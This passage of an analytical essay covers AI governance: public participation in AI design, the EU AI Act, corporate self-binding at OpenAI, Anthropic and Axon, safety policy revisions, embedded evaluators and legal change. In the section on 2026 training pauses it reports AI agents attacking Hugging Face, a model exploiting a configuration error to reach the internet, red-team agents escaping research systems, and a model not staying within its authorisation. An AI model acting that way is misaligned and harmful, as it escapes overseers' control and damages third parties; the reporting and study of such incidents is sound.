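The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the case for participation itself in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He supports public deliberation about how to govern AI, but rejects the assumption that more participation is better. As Maas and Moreno Inglés present his argument, participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or people's involvement in a cooperative system could justify it. Himmelreich thinks AI meets none of these conditions. In his view, AI coerces people only in sectors that already coerce them, such as the courts and public administration. Its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it, and it doesn't create or extend cooperative systems.

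Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that the costs are high, and they want to involve representative groups instead of everybody. On coercion, they reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI because medicine, finance and the courts all rely on it. On pervasive effects, they reply that nobody can separate a system from its social setting, since its designers build values into it. For example, how the designers define "fair" affects how the system treats particular groups.

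The reply about coercion is weak. Maas and Moreno Inglés acknowledge that they use the word in an unusual sense. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, yet few conclude that households should help design it. The reply about effects is better. Two cities with the same social problems could set different thresholds for flagging benefit fraud and so investigate different families, which means the choice of threshold has effects of its own. But this shows only that someone should control that choice on the public's behalf, and an elected council might do that more cheaply than a design workshop.

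Himmelreich's concession about courts and public administration matters more than the dispute over the word "coercion". Many of the systems with the most serious consequences for individuals are used in those sectors, so his argument is compatible with strong public control there, even though it counts against a duty to consult about every photo-sorting app. It also doesn't support the arrangement that Maas and Moreno Inglés criticise. If participation takes substantial resources, participation that the developer is free to ignore is especially hard to justify, because it uses those resources while the developer decides whether anything comes of it.

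### What participants have been able to decide

*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, cites a "recent review" of 80 participatory AI projects. This appears to be *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023), so the figures describe practice up to 2023. The reviewers searched computing and machine-learning publications for papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and coded what developers let participants do.

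| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, its objectives or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leads chose the participants. This supports the fourth premise of the "teeth" argument, at least for published research. The zero in the last row can't show how often people refuse AI successfully because, as Delgado and colleagues note, the 80 projects were AI projects from the start. If residents persuade a city at the first meeting not to build a system, nobody writes a paper about its design for the review to include. The review also didn't examine who controlled the systems after launch.

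Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind these papers. Many wanted to give participants more power, but their organisations' deadlines, budgets and targets stopped them. They could often discuss with participants how to deploy AI, but not whether to deploy it. A participant who relies on a sympathetic researcher therefore also relies on that researcher's managers.

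Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) looked at commercial practice in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. Guidance from 26 of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision power. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

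Only 11% of the survey respondents cited giving affected people agency as a reason for involving stakeholders, while 58% cited understanding stakeholders' needs. Some 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4%, or about five people, had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it themselves, such as job applicants ranked by a hiring tool, but only 11% had involved such people. Companies mostly involved outsiders in testing prototypes or usability, by which point the companies had usually settled the system's purpose. One interviewee who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group said that management cared only about bad press.

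The sample isn't representative of the industry, so the exact percentages could be quite different elsewhere. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through their own online networks. The gap between affecting people and involving them is harder to dismiss, because the same respondents reported both about their own systems.

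### Participation in the EU AI Act

A legislature could turn these invitations into rights. The EU's AI Act does not do so, according to *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025), although the OECD post lists stakeholder involvement as one of the Act's requirements. Ullstein and colleagues searched the Act's non-binding recitals for language about participation between companies and the people who use a system or are affected by its results, then compared that language with the binding articles.

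Of the EU AI Act's 180 recitals, 12 suggested some form of participation. Eight concerned informing people, and five concerned consulting or involving them (one did both). The articles mostly kept the duties to inform and dropped consultation and involvement. For example, Recital 96 suggests that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but neither Article 27, which requires the assessment, nor Article 9, on risk management, includes this suggestion. Only Article 95 explicitly promotes stakeholder participation, and it concerns voluntary codes of conduct.

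In Hohfeld's terms, the original Act gives affected people some claims to information but no claim to consultation. A provider can still consult them, and good times to do so are when it examines data for bias or tests for foreseeable risks, as the Act requires. Ullstein and colleagues identify five groups of duties where participants could contribute knowledge that the provider lacks, but the provider chooses whether to ask. Their analysis doesn't cover public consultations on the EU's own rules, and it predates the amendments of July 2026.

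### Community governance after launch

The OECD post also describes fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. It reports that even highly participatory processes often dissolve once a system is launched, and that control returns to the people who built or commissioned it. The post gives no sample, method or count of cases, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It suggests that this may happen because project teams have developed good methods for involving people in design, but few have set up a body that can decide on later updates or new uses.

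The author is involved in early experiments in doing this. In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners is building a voice-based system for reporting crises, and community councils are meant to oversee its data practices, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI budget allows, and the councils may be too slow for an emergency.

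Legal rights don't stop a council from depending on its funding. A council might have an entrenched right to approve every update and still stop meeting when a two-year grant runs out, even though nobody revoked that right. To protect the council's influence, its founders would have to secure its budget as well as its authority.

### Public input at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, held one of the most prominent public-input exercises in 2023. It recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for Claude's "constitution", a set of written principles used in training. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the group was roughly representative of the US public. After the vote, duplicates were merged and the principles were slightly altered. Anthropic used the result to train a research model,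 and one of the clauses was later used to train a deployed model.

The participants recommended principles, but Anthropic decided which ones would reach its customers. Anthropic had not set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, so participants had no standard for challenging its choices. One clause in a product is still a trace of public input, but it is evidence of influence only if Anthropic would not have adopted something similar anyway. Neither Ovadya and colleagues nor Cohen and Suzor mention a later vote in which the public could revise the principles.

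Meta has held Community Forums, in which members of the public discuss questions about its technology, including generative AI. The forums on AI are meant to be representative, but Ovadya and colleagues report that they only inform Meta's policies and product decisions. Meta can therefore reject a recommendation even if participants agree on it. Meta announced such exercises in both 2022 and 2023, but the public has no standing right to be consulted if Meta chooses when to hold each one and what to ask.

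Meta's Oversight Board, a separate body that reviews content moderation, can make binding decisions about individual posts, but its advice on general policy is not binding. The Board was not designed to represent the public, and Meta has asked more representative groups only for advice.

### Handing over decisions step by step

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, propose a scale called the Democracy Levels. It specifies which parts of a decision an organisation has given up control of, whereas Arnstein's ladder describes participation in general.

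| Level | What the democratic process does | What the organisation still controls |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | Makes recommendations when asked | The question, and whether to follow the answer |
| L2 | Produces a full decision that takes effect by default | Changes or vetoes, under a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | When to start the process, and on what subject |
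| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically, for instance before each new model | The conditions that trigger it and the rules it follows |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | Nothing within the agreed area |

They place Meta's Community Forums at L1, and arguably Anthropic's exercise too. Anthropic could have reached L2 by announcing in advance how it would merge, edit and reject principles. This seemingly small change would have let an outsider check whether the company had kept to its own rules.

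A high level doesn't make a right entrenched, because a company could announce an L4 process and later cancel it. Ovadya and colleagues separately ask whether the organisation can bind itself legally and technically. They also warn against giving binding power to a group that is poorly informed or unrepresentative, which takes account of Himmelreich's worry about bad decisions. An organisation could start with short-lived powers, such as a decision that binds it for two years, and extend them if the process works well.

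Maas and Moreno Inglés instead propose a law requiring developers to include an independent person or body trained in stakeholder involvement, who would suggest whom to invite and check what developers did with the input. Developers would also have to disclose that input and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result. This would remove part of the developer's discretion, but the proposal doesn't specify whether the independent body could block a release. If it could only criticise, developers would have to explain themselves more often but could still release the system.

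### Records of what participants changed

Participants also lose influence when nobody remembers what they achieved. Suppose residents complain that a city's image generator leaves wheelchair ramps out of its street designs, and the supplier fixes it. Two years later a new version omits the ramps again, and the staff who handled the complaint no longer work there.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for such cases. The complaint would get a permanent identifier linked to the supplier's change and to a test of the system's behaviour before and after it. The city would repeat the test on every later version, so even someone who had never heard of the complaint could see if the failure returned. The ledger can also record credits that pay people whose tests remain useful, and a "capability voucher" that lets authorised community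 representatives limit or pause a function of the system.

The vouchers work only where an organisation has agreed to apply them (the "adoption boundary"). A city that adopts them through an internal policy can presumably drop them, while a procurement contract could bind its supplier. Mushkani derived the design from documents about four urban AI projects and has not yet shown that it works in a deployed system. The ledger can also show that the supplier added ramps after residents asked for them, but not that their request caused the change.

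### Challenging a decision without an invitation

Cohen and Suzor think companies need to combine consultation with contestation, which lets outsiders challenge a company's decisions and expect a response. This follows Pettit's view that citizens need courts, ombudsmen and similar institutions to dispute decisions that ignore their interests. Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for contestation.

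People must be able to organise, because most formal routes for appealing against AI decisions deal with one complaint at a time, while a fault may affect thousands of people who could share the cost of proving it. Cohen and Suzor suggest giving interest groups legal standing to bring cases and letting data cooperatives negotiate with developers over the use of their members' data. They also want access to depend on objective criteria, so that companies and officials cannot choose which critics get it.

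Separation of powers divides authority among actors who can check one another, such as safety staff, auditors, suppliers and regulators. These actors need protection from dismissal. Google dissolved its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members, and Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed hands. Company boards and safety policies can be vulnerable too. Dividing authority also slows decisions, which is partly intended but can be harmful when a fault needs quick correction.

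A company that controls the evidence about its system can also influence which complaints seem credible, so independent information is necessary. Social media platforms have sometimes blocked outside researchers, and many audit rules still depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Cohen and Suzor recommend published audits, public incident databases and access rights for researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a conditional right to platform data for studying systemic risks.

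These proposals are tentative, and Cohen and Suzor call for experiments to test them. But Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, shows how several routes can work together. People complained to the department and campaigned on social media, a whistleblower helped bring the problem into the press, and lawyers brought a class action. The Ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission also examined the scheme. Together they exposed its errors and illegality, and the critics could act without an invitation from the department.

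Because Robodebt was a government scheme, its critics could turn to parliamentary inquiries and an ombudsman. Critics of a private developer may have neither, and may also lack a legal ground for a class action. Cohen and Suzor warn that a developer may use its terms of service to make class actions harder.

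## Promises and boards that AI companies set up to bind themselves

A private developer can answer its critics by offering to limit itself. It may promise to release a model only after the model passes certain tests, or create a board that can dismiss its chief executive. This is called self-binding, where a party limits its own later choices so that others can rely on it. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast, plug their ears and ignore any later order to untie him. This worked because he couldn't reach the knots and the sailors followed his original order.

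An AI company can gain from binding itself. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI may refuse to join a company that could drop its safety rules next month, and a government may regulate less if it trusts the company to restrain itself. But the company can still revoke a public promise that nothing else enforces.

### The argument from competition

The argument against relying on AI companies to bind themselves has three premises. A promise not to release a dangerous model is easy to keep until the company has one that customers want. The company that wrote the promise can usually amend it. And rivals have a reason to break similar promises, because they can take customers from a company that waits.

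Invented figures can show how the premises work together. A developer has promised to hold back a model until outside testers approve it, and testing will take another three months. Waiting would cost the developer $2 billion if a rival releases a similar model in that time, but only $300 million if the rival waits too. Breaking the promise openly would cost $1 billion in lost contracts and lawsuits. The developer would therefore lose less by keeping its promise than by breaking it only if the rival also waits. If it could amend the promise in a blog post and lose only $100 million in goodwill, it would do better to amend whatever the rival did.

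The developer could make its promise more credible by giving someone else a veto over amendments, or by getting its rivals to accept the same limit. The example also assumes that decision-makers care only about money. Some directors and employees would give up a lot of money to avoid a disaster, and several AI companies have tried to put such people in charge.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

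OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had an unusually powerful board of this kind. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, chief executive Sam Altman had helped design this structure to protect the company from market incentives.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public few details. Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive five days after he was dismissed.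 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to dismiss him, left the board.

No court found that the board had exceeded its powers. The board had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but could not make the decision last when investors and staff opposed it. The first premise fits this case well. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion and many employees held valuable equity, so enforcing the directors' judgement would have been expensive for the people whose cooperation they needed.

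The case is weaker evidence about how a dispute over safety would go, because the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might keep the support of more employees. But it would have to persuade them first, and the board's formal right to dismiss Altman was meant to work without persuading employees.

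### What the restructuring of 2025 left in place

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have given up control in exchange for shares. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

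The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection and the California attorney general's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI record the conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

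These conditions are harder to remove than an internal policy because OpenAI agreed to them with officials who can go to court. The attorneys general had already shown some power over OpenAI, since the company changed its plan while it needed their agreement. The internal checks are less independent. The Foundation's directors could remove the company's directors, but at first the two groups were mostly the same people. Only Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

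A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects more pressure when OpenAI sells shares to the public. If its structure makes it hard to get a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse more easily than a company's own board could. But elections and policy changes may replace the officials who negotiated the conditions with others who care less about them.

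### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, chose a different arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that status only permits directors to consider the public and doesn't make them accountable to it. In 2023 Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock, Class T, to a trust run by five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

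Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Anthropic announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it added that the trustees elect successors in consultation with the company.

The trustees can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that would significantly alter the company. They have no direct power over management. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the same limit in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to elect directors willing to appoint one.

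The Trust's share of the board grew as planned. The Trust elected one of five directors in late 2023. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston cites Anthropic's announcement on 14 April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority, well before the September 2027 deadline. Anthropic kept this promise while the company's value was rising steeply, though no public dispute suggests that its owners wanted to break it.

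Under a "failsafe", a sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic and the trustees can also agree on changes. Anthropic defends the failsafe as a way to repair an experiment that might go wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, objects that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

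The public can't enforce the purpose of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough can do so. If the trustees neglected safety to please Anthropic, the parties able to enforce the Trust's purpose might be the ones who benefited from that neglect.

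### How the stock-market listing changes the Trust's position

Anthropic's listing documents also give its founders significant power. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts and finds that the first gave the founders no special share, but a later one added a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the vote on everything put to stockholders. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, which has no fixed expiry date. The Trust still elects directors through its own Class T stock.

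According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust directly elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the stockholders elect another three, which gives the founders the decisive vote. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, already has a seat on it.

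If the founders and the Trust agree, the Trust's nominees hold four of the seven board seats. If they disagree, the Trust can count on only three, the same number as the founders. The seventh director, whom both sides once accepted and whom the Trust can't remove alone, may then decide the outcome. That director could side with the Trust, but "a majority of the board" still overstates what the Trust could achieve against the founders' opposition.

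The founders may also be able to override the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can do so together with employees, who hold a separate class of shares with votes on special matters. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left and the Class F share is gone. He doubts that the trustees would focus on safety, and considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

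Anthropic's outside investors face much tighter limits than its founders, who could outvote them even if the investors bought every share on offer. The political theorist Jon Elster, who had used Ulysses as his model of self-binding, later conceded in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions often bind other people instead of their authors. Anthropic's structure fits that description, since it may protect the company's mission from shareholders who want faster profits but relies on the founders to restrain themselves.

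### An advisory board at Axon

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that could only advise. The board had an early success in 2019, when it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras and Axon agreed not to do so at that time.

In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Within days, nine members of the board had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

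The board's vote didn't stop Axon from announcing the drones, but the resignations may have helped to stop the project. It is hard to say how much difference the nine resignations made, because other critics were also attacking the plan. Members can also resign only once, and those who left could no longer advise Axon against its next product. The board's 2019 success against face recognition was also temporary. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

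| Who holds the power | What they can do | Who can overrule or change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Nobody formally; staff and investors forced a reversal |
| OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | Appoint and remove the company's directors | The attorneys general can enforce its conditions or agree to change them |
| Foundation's safety committee | Halt a release | The Foundation's board chooses its members, within those conditions |
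| Anthropic's Trust | Elect and remove certain directors | Supermajorities of stockholders under the 2023 rules; founders with employees after the listing, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Advise | The chief executive could ignore its advice |

### Anthropic's policy before and after 2026

AI companies also bind themselves through written safety policies. These policies list capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons, and the safeguards the company should have in place when a model gains such a capability.

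Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The first version allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, and a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but didn't need the Trust's consent.

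The policy did affect Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for biological and similar weapons. It met its security standard, but about a week earlier it had weakened that standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems handling the model's weights. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the timing.

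Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

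Anthropic's reasons were that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

The last reason is the third premise of the argument from competition, put forward by a company that had once promised to act otherwise. It has some force, because a pause by one company may achieve little if others take its customers and staff. But the old pledge was valuable mainly when rivals kept going. A company that will pause only with a comfortable lead has promised to stop when stopping would do it relatively little harm. Anthropic at least made the change openly, which is better than leaving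 in place a promise it no longer intended to honour.

Version 3.0 relies more on disclosure in place of the pledge. Anthropic publishes plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models, some with outside review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of the first report on the risk of models automating AI research. It then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. The reviewers could therefore influence Anthropic's reasoning, but reviewing a report doesn't give them the power to stop a model.

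### Adjustment clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, barred the release of any model that still posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. The April 2025 version loosened this rule. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that OpenAI would consider releasing "high-risk" models with suitable protections, and did not rule out releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate opinion, and said it would handle that risk through terms of use and monitoring.

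The 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public admission is useful because it would alert critics and regulators, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions.

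Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research company, attached broader conditions to its commitments. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind argued that they would reduce risk for society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

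All three companies have written competition into their policies. This confirms the second premise, since each company could revise its own rules. It supports the third premise less directly, because it shows that the companies fear losing ground to rivals but not how much they would lose. The fear is probably sincere. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI, and it won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

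### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its AI training in 2026, even though rivals could have continued. In July, agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the tighter security required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

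OpenAI's written policy contributed to its decision to pause training. The company had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and the policy required safeguards at that level during development as well as at release. But OpenAI itself judged how dangerous Astra was and when its safeguards were good enough, and it restarted the large training run on 28 August. It might well have paused without any policy, because its agents had just attacked another company and it needed to prevent another attack. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI planned to update the policy as its models became more capable.

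A second pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

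OpenAI didn't need an outsider's approval to resume frontier AI training. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

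Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Such a model could also harm customers and expose OpenAI to claims, so both commercial caution and the public interest favoured withholding it.

These decisions count against the strongest version of the first premise. OpenAI accepted real setbacks when its most advanced models were at stake, though the immediate danger of another incident may have made continuing look risky too. But OpenAI remained free to reverse these decisions, and it ended both training pauses on its own judgement. The pauses were also short. Losing two weeks or 11 days of training is a much smaller sacrifice than halting for six months while a rival takes the lead, so a company's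 willingness to accept the first is only limited evidence that it would accept the second.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow the development of the most advanced AI and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that endorsed outside evaluation.

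The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for the work and with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who does significant other business with the company being evaluated. An evaluator that fears losing a valuable partner may be less willing to publish bad news.

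METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up its right to block them. Anthropic can ask for the removal of only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

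On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for useful but limited projects. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but can't ask it to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

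According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators fall well short of Altman's September pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging and can speak only to certain people. METR's study of one large training run is narrower than the survey it had proposed. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will treat the agreements as a first step, and two of them already allow for further work. But the gap between the pledge and the agreements shows how much a company can still decide after making a public promise.

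Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, remaining staff may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, which could make access less useful than its formal terms suggest.

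Even evaluators with good access to a model can learn only so much from testing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. A careful evaluator may therefore report uncertainty when the public wants to know whether a model is safe, and a company can cite that uncertainty as a reason to continue.

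Of the pledges made in September 2026, Anthropic's waiver of its right to block METR's reports comes closest to self-binding, because METR can publish even if the company objects. METR reportedly has the right to inspect and publish, but not to stop training or a release. These rights would also be much weaker if Anthropic could end METR's access after a damaging report, which has not yet been tested.

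## How legal rights of oversight are delayed, narrowed or left unenforced

A company can't repeal a statute the way it can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator. But legislatures can repeal statutes, and a statute is of little use unless officials have the money and the will to enforce it. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators postponed or rewrote some of the best-known AI laws before anyone could use the main rights in them.

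### Four kinds of institutional change

The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that rules are never fully settled. Every rule distributes resources, so those who lose from it have a reason to keep working against it. No rule is precise enough to cover every future situation, and the people who apply it often did not write it. Change therefore tends to start in the gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement.

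They distinguish four kinds of change. Which kind is likely depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block change (their "veto possibilities") and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example outside AI | When it is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Market institutions overtaking state control in China | Weak vetoes, little discretion |
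| Layering | Someone adds new rules to the old ones or beside them | Voluntary pensions beside public pensions in Europe | Strong vetoes, little discretion |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while circumstances change its effect | The US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise | Strong vetoes, much discretion |
| Conversion | The rule stays the same but people use it for new ends | Companies using an 1890 law against business trusts to hinder unions | Weak vetoes, much discretion |

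The examples of drift and conversion come from *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015), which points out that drift can be a deliberate strategy. Someone who wants a minimum wage to shrink only has to prevent a vote to raise it, rather than win a vote to cut it.

The four kinds overlap in practice, and the same amendment can be displacement for one duty and layering for the law as a whole. Distinguishing them still helps in tracking oversight rights, because someone who checks only whether a law is still on the books will notice displacement but miss the other three.

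### Displacement in Washington and Colorado

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Nobody outside the White House could veto the change, because an executive order rests on the president's own authority. A memorandum of April 2025 still directed federal agencies to provide human oversight and a route of appeal when they use "high-impact" AI, but it dealt with the government's own use of AI and did not restore the developers' duty to report.

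Colorado's AI Act took longer to remove because the state legislature had to vote to replace it. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators later moved the date to 30 June 2026. The AI company x.AI challenged the Act in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, about six weeks before the start date, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

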